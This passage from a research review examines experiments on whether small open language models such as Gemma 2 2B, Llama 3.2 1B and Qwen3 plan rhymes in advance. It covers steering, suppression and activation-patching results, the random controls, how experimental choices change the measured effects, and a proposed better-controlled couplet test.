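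The forcefulness of the intervention also makes the result harder to interpret. Once the model has written "around" at the start of a line, it may be less likely to end the line with the same word. The injection may have had its effect at the start of the line instead of the end, and disrupted whatever the model would otherwise have done. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the Claude result does not carry over to these models, but weaker evidence that their newline states contain no plan.

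### The recount of the redirected lines

The rise from 21 to 38 lines with the smaller Gemma transcoder looks like a modest success. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. The starting count is not zero because "about" and "around" share a vowel, and the unaltered model sometimes switches from one sound to the other, as in "Her father was nowhere to be found."

Jacopin's original rule counted a line as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected rhyme family, so a line that only repeated the injected word, "around", also counted. Jacopin therefore recounted the lines under stricter rules. Excluding lines that end in "around" leaves 17 without the intervention and 23 with it, a difference well within chance. Excluding all lines that contain "around" leaves 17 without the intervention and none with it.

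The strictest counts do not support Jacopin's conclusion that steering removes the redirected rhymes the model would have produced by itself. These counts exclude lines containing "around", which leaves only 17 of the 720 steered lines. At the model's normal rate, one would expect less than one redirected line among those 17, so finding none is no evidence that steering lowered the rate.

The fairest of these counts, which excludes only lines ending in "around", shows no clear change in either direction. Jacopin devised the recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory. Even so, it explains the apparent success, since most of the rise came from lines that ended in the injected word itself.

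### Patching the newline

The remaining doubt is that Jacopin may have injected the wrong features. Activation patching avoids this problem because it needs no features or transcoder.

Jacopin used pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied the hidden states at the newline after that word, at every layer, from one poem into the other, and the model then wrote the fourth line. Since the poems otherwise match, the copied states can't bring in a different subject or style.

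This test covers only Gemma 2 2B because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely to detect a change. The test requires poems whose third line starts a new rhyme, and Llama rhymed at most 8% of the time on those.

With the patch, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, and 11 lines is less than 1% of the total. The patch also had little effect on the poem's own rhyme, which ended 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it. If the model had been taking its rhyme from the newline, most of those 357 lines (28% of the total) should have switched to the other rhyme.

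The newline states of the two poems differed, so they contained some information about the word before them. The patch affected the text slightly, raising the number of times the model opened its line with the other poem's cue word from 4 to 33. As in the injection experiment, the information in the newline state influenced the next word but had faded by the time the model reached the rhyme.

Jacopin ran several controls. Replacing a state with itself changed nothing, and neither did patching the state at a word in the middle of a line, where the two poems have identical states. Patching from a poem whose cue word had the same rhyme did not significantly change the rhyming rate.

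These controls all check that the patch has no effect when it should have none. Another check would be to patch the cue word in an early layer, which worked in other models of about this size in *Where's the Plan?*. If it also worked in Gemma 2 2B, that would confirm that Jacopin's setup can detect a redirected rhyme.

### Size, hidden plans or improvisation?

Jacopin considers three explanations for why no plan was found: the models are too small, the plan exists in a form the tools can't detect, or the models improvise.

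Model size is a plausible explanation, since the largest model in the stress test has 2.6 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far bigger, although Anthropic has not published its size. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen3 models rhyme least and respond least to steering toward a new rhyme. But size alone doesn't predict whether a model uses the newline, because patching the newline had almost no effect even in Llama 3 70B.

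The most useful comparison may be within the Gemma 2 family. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the newline in the 9B model, while Jacopin could not in the 2B model. They used different interventions and prompts, so researchers would have to run the same experiment on both models. If they confirmed the difference, they could compare these closely related models to see what the larger one had learned.

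In the prolepsis paper, Jacopin suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, rhyme words appear in the middle layers and fade before the output. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, they persist to the end. The main experiment behind this idea is very small. With all its layers in place, Gemma produced two rhymes in ten couplets. It produced none when Jacopin made it skip layers 22 to 25, but eight when it skipped only layers 24 and 25. The two models also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth, and Jacopin now calls the idea a hypothesis.

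A hidden plan is harder to rule out. Anthropic's researchers found their planned words by tracing backward from the output, whereas Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote. That search favours features that act just before a word appears, which may be why the features it found worked only there. The patching test avoids this problem, but it covers only one position in one model. A plan in Gemma 2 2B could still be at the cue word or spread over several tokens. Nainani and colleagues searched all positions in the same model, but only on the carrot couplet and only for features that encode a specific word.

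Improvisation is the simplest explanation for all of these results. An earlier version of the stress test presented it as a finding, but Jacopin, after criticism from reviewers, now writes that the plan was "not recovered", which is more accurate than saying it doesn't exist. The only direct evidence of improvisation is the circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for "habit", where the word's features mattered only at the last step.

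There is now fairly strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not plan its rhymes at the newline, and the best guess is that it improvises them. The evidence is much weaker for Llama 3.2 1B and the small Qwen3 models, which rhyme so rarely in these experiments that it is hard to tell how they do it.

### What planning from 1B parameters means

Maar and colleagues base their conclusion about small models mainly on two findings. Steering at the cue word changed the rhyme in every model, and the words before the rhyme made the right rhyme family more likely than chance.

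The steering result is compatible with all of Jacopin's findings, because a model that only retrieves the rhyme sound from the cue word would be affected by a change at that word but not by one at the newline.

Jacopin originally thought that simple methods could not affect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. In the prolepsis paper, six methods other than Jacopin's later approach, including steering vectors and activation patching, never produced the intended word. Maar and colleagues did succeed with steering vectors, but their test was very different. Jacopin intervened at the final prompt token and counted a success only if one particular word became the most likely, while Maar and colleagues steered mostly at the cue word and accepted any word with the right sound. Jacopin later judged that requiring the target word to rank first had been the wrong measure.

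The finding about the words before the rhyme is stronger evidence against pure improvisation. If the rhyme affected only a small model's choice of the last word, the words before it should not indicate the right rhyme family once the first line is hidden. But a subject shared by both lines, or a word or two chosen just before the rhyme to suit it, could explain some of this finding.

Gemma 2 2B's line about the carrot would probably fail this test, because someone who saw only "A tasty treat, a crunchy" would be more likely to add "snack" than "habit". Maar and colleagues measured a tendency over many lines, so individual failures like this one don't contradict their result.

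Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how planning is defined. Maar and colleagues count a stored rhyme sound as forward planning, whereas Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the word itself. If Gemma 2 2B stored the sound of "grab it" and used it to find "habit" at the end of the line, it would be planning forward under the first definition but improvising under the second.

An experimenter could use Jacopin's pairs of poems to test directly whether Gemma 2 2B does more than that. They would patch the cue word in an early layer, let the model write the fourth line, and keep the lines that switch to the new rhyme. They would then give an unaltered copy of the model each of these lines without its last word or the rest of the poem. If the copy completed the lines with words from the new rhyme family more often than chance, Gemma 2 2B must have chosen some of the earlier words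 to suit the rhyme.

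## How do the choices made in the experiment change its result?

Suppressing one rhyme word and injecting another requires choosing how strongly to intervene, which features to use and what to count as success. Jacopin varied several of these choices in the September 2026 stress test on small models, and some changed the measured effect by a factor of thousands. Two studies may therefore disagree about planning because of their settings as much as their models.

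### Steering strength

For each of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme family, Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 at every token of the prompt and recorded the probability that the injected word would come next. These are the best results, with the suppressed rhyme family in the first column (16K and 20K are transcoders with about 16,000 and 20,000 features per layer):

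| Combination | Best strength | Probability before | Times baseline | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, -out | 25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 9,974,880 | 0.482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, -ee | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 806,260 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (16K), -ation | 25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 33,860 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (20K), -teen | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 157 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 1.7B (20K), -teen | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.4 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
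| Qwen3 0.6B (20K), -ation | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 1.7B (20K), -ation | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The best strength ranges from 1 to 25, so a study that used one value throughout would understate most of these effects. These numbers also can't be compared with those from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used multiples of a feature's normal or maximum activation. Jacopin's strength is the amount of a feature's decoder vector added to the hidden state.

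The exact strength mattered little where the effect was large. Raising it from 10, the value used in Jacopin's earlier work, to 25 increased the probability from 0.457 to 0.482 in Gemma and from 0.777 to 0.853 in Llama. Changing software versions while keeping the weights identical made a bigger difference to the same Llama figure, lowering it from 0.777 to 0.687. In the four weakest combinations, no strength came close to changing the text.

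### A large ratio can be a small probability

In the third row, the injected word is "myself". Before the intervention, its probability was about one in 3.7 million. Multiplying that by 33,860 gives

2.7 × 10⁻⁷ × 33,860 ≈ 0.009

so the model would still write something else 99 times in 100.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), make the two figures easier to reconcile. The intervention raised the log-odds of "myself" from −15.1 to −4.7, a gain of 10.4. An even chance would have required a gain of 15.1. The ratio therefore measures the strength of the intervention's effect, but the probability is needed to tell whether that effect was large enough to matter.

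Jacopin counts an effect as behavioural only if the word reaches a probability of at least 0.1. Only Gemma and Llama meet this threshold. Reporting only ratios could make the Qwen3 result look like a success.

### Which feature to inject

The figure of 33,860 also depends on which feature was injected. Jacopin first injected the top feature of the target's rhyme group, which made "myself" only 3.5 times as likely. The larger figure came from injecting the feature whose decoder vector was most similar to "myself". With the -teen rhymes, however, the broad feature worked about three times better than the word-specific one.

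The choice of transcoder also affects the result. With Qwen3 0.6B and the -ation rhyme, the best result was 33,860 times baseline with one transcoder and 5.4 times with the other. Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder rather than the model. This pair supports that conclusion, but the full range in the table is harder to interpret because model and transcoder changed together: Gemma and Llama used transcoders from one developer, and the Qwen3 models used another's.

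Even the rule for ranking candidate features can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison on Llama, Jacopin ranked the cross-layer transcoder's features by what they write to their own layer, and the transcoder seemed useless, raising the target's probability by less than one in a million. When the features were ranked by their strongest effect on any layer they write to, the increase was 0.87 to 0.92.

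### Starting from a poem or from a vocabulary

Anthropic's researchers traced "rabbit" back from a finished line and kept the features that had contributed to it, regardless of which words those features directly promoted. Jacopin had a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and no tool that could build attribution graphs for these transcoders on it, so instead searched for features by the words they promote.

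The two searches tend to find different kinds of feature. A search by promoted words will readily find features like the "say rabbit" group in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It could easily miss features like the "rabbit" ones at the line break, because a feature that is active when a model reads "rabbit" may promote words that tend to come next, such as "hole".

Experimenters who inject different features can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, each correct for the feature they used. Injecting a "say around" feature at the newline makes the new line start with "around", so one experimenter might conclude that the newline controls only the next word. Another might inject a planned-word feature at the same newline and see the rhyme change.

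Tracing back from a finished poem introduces bias, because researchers can only explain words the model wrote, and they tend to publish the graphs they can interpret. But this method doesn't always find plans. When Hanna and Ameisen traced back from completed couplets in Qwen3, they mostly found features for sounds.

### Does suppression do anything?

To see what suppression adds, Jacopin repeated three of the Qwen3 combinations with injection alone:

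| Combination | Injection alone | With suppression | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, -teen | 47.5 times baseline | 49.5 times | 96% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, -ation | 1.83 times | 5.4 times | a third |
| Qwen3 1.7B, -teen | 1.21 times | 16.4 times | a fourteenth |

The last two shares overstate the effect of injection, because an intervention with no effect still scores 1 times baseline. Measured by the rise above baseline, injection alone kept 96%, 19% and 1% of the effect. So suppression can be nearly redundant or account for almost the whole effect, and nobody could have predicted which from the design.

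The word "suppression" is also misleading here, because the features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the final token in all seven combinations. Forcing them down only added a second intervention that steered the model away from the old rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, suppression acted on features that were active at the line break.

Some experiments described as suppress-and-inject include no suppression. In the first Llama sweep of Jacopin's April paper on prolepsis, 36 of the 47 combinations of prompt and injected word used injection alone, because the transcoder had no suitable features to suppress.

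### What the random controls rule out

Jacopin ran random controls on the three combinations with the strongest effects.

The first control replaced the injected feature with one of ten random features from the same layer. Every feature promotes some token, and for most of the random features, that token's probability also peaked when the injection was at the final position (all ten in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen3). An added vector has the most direct route to the output from the end of the prompt, so a peak there isn't evidence that the model chooses its rhyme at that point.

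The size of the peak is more informative. The best random feature gave its own token a probability of 0.000004 in Gemma and 0.003 in Llama, compared with 0.482 and 0.853 for the rhyme features. In Qwen3, the chosen feature did only four times better than the best random one, so that result may have little to do with rhyme.

The second control used random directions of the same length as the injected vector, to check whether any disturbance of that size would make the target word likely. The target's probability stayed below 0.00007 across all 60 random features and directions.

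However, many of these random draws produced large ratios, raising "that" and "myself" to between 10 and 200 times their baseline probabilities, probably because almost any push at the last token favours common words. Before the experiment, Jacopin had registered a limit of ten times baseline for the random draws. Only Gemma stayed within it, and Jacopin then switched to absolute probabilities and disclosed the change. The switch was sensible, but the need for it also casts doubt on the bottom four rows of the first table. Their best results, 3.8 to 157 times baseline, are no larger than those from random vectors elsewhere, and Jacopin ran no random controls for these rows.

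The third control kept the same features but replaced or shuffled the model's weights. The best result was 3.5 times baseline in a Gemma with random weights and 99 times baseline in one whose trained weights Jacopin had shuffled, compared with nearly ten million times in the unmodified model. This rules out the possibility that the code or the scoring creates the effect without any learned structure, but it doesn't show whether that structure is a plan.

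As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed random features in their "a" and "an" task. Setting random features to zero sometimes made the models worse at choosing the article, but multiplying them never made the models better. An improvement after multiplying selected features is therefore stronger evidence that those features matter than a decline after setting them to zero.

### Is one multiplier one dose?

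Steering vectors don't require researchers to choose features, but researchers still have to choose how strongly to steer. Maar and colleagues multiplied the average difference between two rhyme families by 1.5 in all 23 models. Jacopin objects that the length of this difference varies widely between models, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier therefore adds a vector of length 6 in Llama 3.2 1B and 174 in Gemma 2 2B.

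Whether those are different doses depends on how long the hidden states are. If, to use invented numbers, their length were 12 in the Llama model and 348 in Gemma, the added vector would be half as long as the hidden state in both, and the doses would match. Jacopin doesn't report these lengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this problem by setting the size of their steering vector as a fraction of the hidden state's length.

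Maar and colleagues point out that their method also has a natural scale, because a multiplier of 1 always covers the distance between the two families' averages.

The objection therefore barely weakens the finding that steering changes the rhyme. It matters more for comparisons between models, where a weak effect may only reflect a badly chosen steering strength. But the length of the added vectors doesn't fully explain the differences between models. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B, the share of rhyming lines rose by 20 percentage points, whereas it had fallen in Llama 3.2 3B. It still rose in one model and fell in the other after Jacopin matched the vectors' absolute lengths.

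### One method, two outcomes

Contrastive steering, which uses the difference between two averages, worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tested. But in Jacopin's April paper it failed on Gemma 2 2B, never producing the target word in 2,520 attempts across 120 pairs of rhyme groups and seven steering strengths.

The code was probably not at fault, because Jacopin used the same procedure to change the answer to a factual question, and "Berlin" replaced "Paris" with a probability of 39%. Strength is also an unlikely cause, because Jacopin tried values up to 16. Three other differences could explain the result.

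One choice that affects the result is the token position at which the model is steered. Jacopin steered at the final token of the prompt, where later layers could still retrieve the original sound from the cue word, while Maar and colleagues mostly steered at the cue word itself.

The prompts also differ. Jacopin's stopped just before the rhyme, as in "And found a hidden passage", and few words from another rhyme family can finish such a line. In the other study, the model wrote the whole second line, so it could fit the line to the new ending. Being able to write the whole line also made a large difference when Anthropic injected "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku.

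The success measure may matter most. Jacopin counted an intervention as successful only if one particular word became the model's first choice, while Maar and colleagues accepted any word from the target family. In Jacopin's tests, the preferred word typically led the target by about 25 logits, or odds of roughly 70 billion to one, so an intervention could close most of the gap and still score zero. Activation patching lowered the preferred word's score by 9.7 logits, which cuts its odds by a factor of about 17,000, but this also counted as a complete failure.

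Jacopin later blamed the success measure and the lack of suppression. Lack of suppression doesn't fit contrastive steering, because subtracting the average for the old rhyme already pushes the model away from it. The September test on Gemma 2 2B gives some support to the other explanation. Jacopin measured the share of lines that rhymed in that test, and contrastive steering changed it, though in an unexpected direction. The earlier scoring counted only the chosen word as a success, so it would have missed such a change. Nobody has varied position, prompt and measure one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

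### How precise is a rate of 70%?

Sampling error can also make two studies seem to disagree. Anthropic's best-known success rate, 70%, comes from a test on 25 poems. Lindsey and colleagues don't give the underlying count, but it was probably 35 of 50, because they injected two different words and 25 attempts could not give exactly 70% (17 successes would be 68%, and 18 would be 72%).

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. For a success rate p in n attempts, its limits are

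(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 50, this gives about 56% to 81%. A second study could find 60% or 80% without contradicting the first.

The formula assumes 50 independent attempts. But some poems are probably easier to redirect than others, so the two injections into each poem will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would contain only 25 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 84%.

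In *Where's the Plan?*, the width of the interval around a result depends on whether lines from the same pair of prompts count as independent. The best newline patch in Gemma 3 27B redirected 63% of 100 lines, but the rates for the five pairs of prompts ranged from 40% to 90%. Treating the lines as independent would give an interval of 53% to 72%. The researchers instead resampled whole pairs 10,000 times, which gave an interval of 48% to 78%, about as wide as 40 independent lines would give.

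### A couplet test for an open model

A small research group could run a better experiment. Gemma 2 9B and 2B would be good subjects, because changes at the newline affect the rhyme in 9B but apparently not in 2B.

The researchers write pairs of first lines that differ only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear", until they have 60 pairs for which the unaltered model rhymes at least half the time with either cue word. Each prompt ends at the newline, so the model has to write the whole second line. The researchers use ten pairs to choose settings and the other 50 for the results, so that picking the best of many settings doesn't inflate the published rates.

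The researchers start with activation patching because it has no strength to tune. They copy the hidden state from one prompt of a pair to the other, at the cue word in one run and at the newline in another. They then repeat the test with steering vectors at three strengths, where the vector is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times as long as the hidden state. They use the ten practice pairs to choose the layer, and they report the results for all three strengths.

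**Controls.** Each control addresses a different way of being misled:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Copy the newline's own state back | The code changes nothing by mistake |
| Copy the newline state from a line with a different cue word but the same rhyme | Only a new rhyme sound redirects the line |
| Copy the newline state from an unrelated sentence | A foreign state alone is not enough |
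| Add a random vector of the same length at the newline | A push of that size is not enough |
| Patch the cue word in an early layer | The test can detect a redirected rhyme |

**Success measure.** A line counts as redirected if its last word rhymes with the new cue word and the line doesn't contain that word. After a patch from "fear", a line ending in "appear" succeeds and one ending in "fear" fails. This excludes lines that merely repeat the injected word, which produced most of an apparent rise in Jacopin's stress test. Failed lines stay in the total, so a strong intervention can't shrink the sample.

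This measure would be wrong for an experiment that injects a single word such as "green", because it would reject lines that end as intended. Researchers should instead use a version of the regeneration test by Maar and colleagues, checking whether an unaltered copy of the model completes the altered lines with "green" more often than it does the unaltered lines. Lines that contain "green" before the ending count as failures. The same test, scored by rhyme family, would show whether patched lines lead up to their new rhyme.

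**Sample size.** With five pairs, the interval in *Where's the Plan?* extended 15 percentage points either side of the result. If new pairs vary about as much, 50 of them would reduce this to

15 × √(5/50) ≈ 5 points

Using 50 pairs instead of five would reduce the uncertainty far more than sampling ten times as many lines from the same five, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between pairs. At 20 lines per pair, 50 pairs would give 1,000 lines per condition, and ten conditions would require 10,000 lines per model. That is not many more than the 8,640 lines Jacopin sampled on one consumer graphics card, though from smaller models.

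The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as a positive result. A reasonable rule is that patching the newline must redirect more lines than every control meant to have no effect, and at least half as many as the early patch at the cue word. A fixed percentage would be too strict for a model that rhymes only half the time. If the newline patch fails this test, the upper end of its confidence interval shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed.
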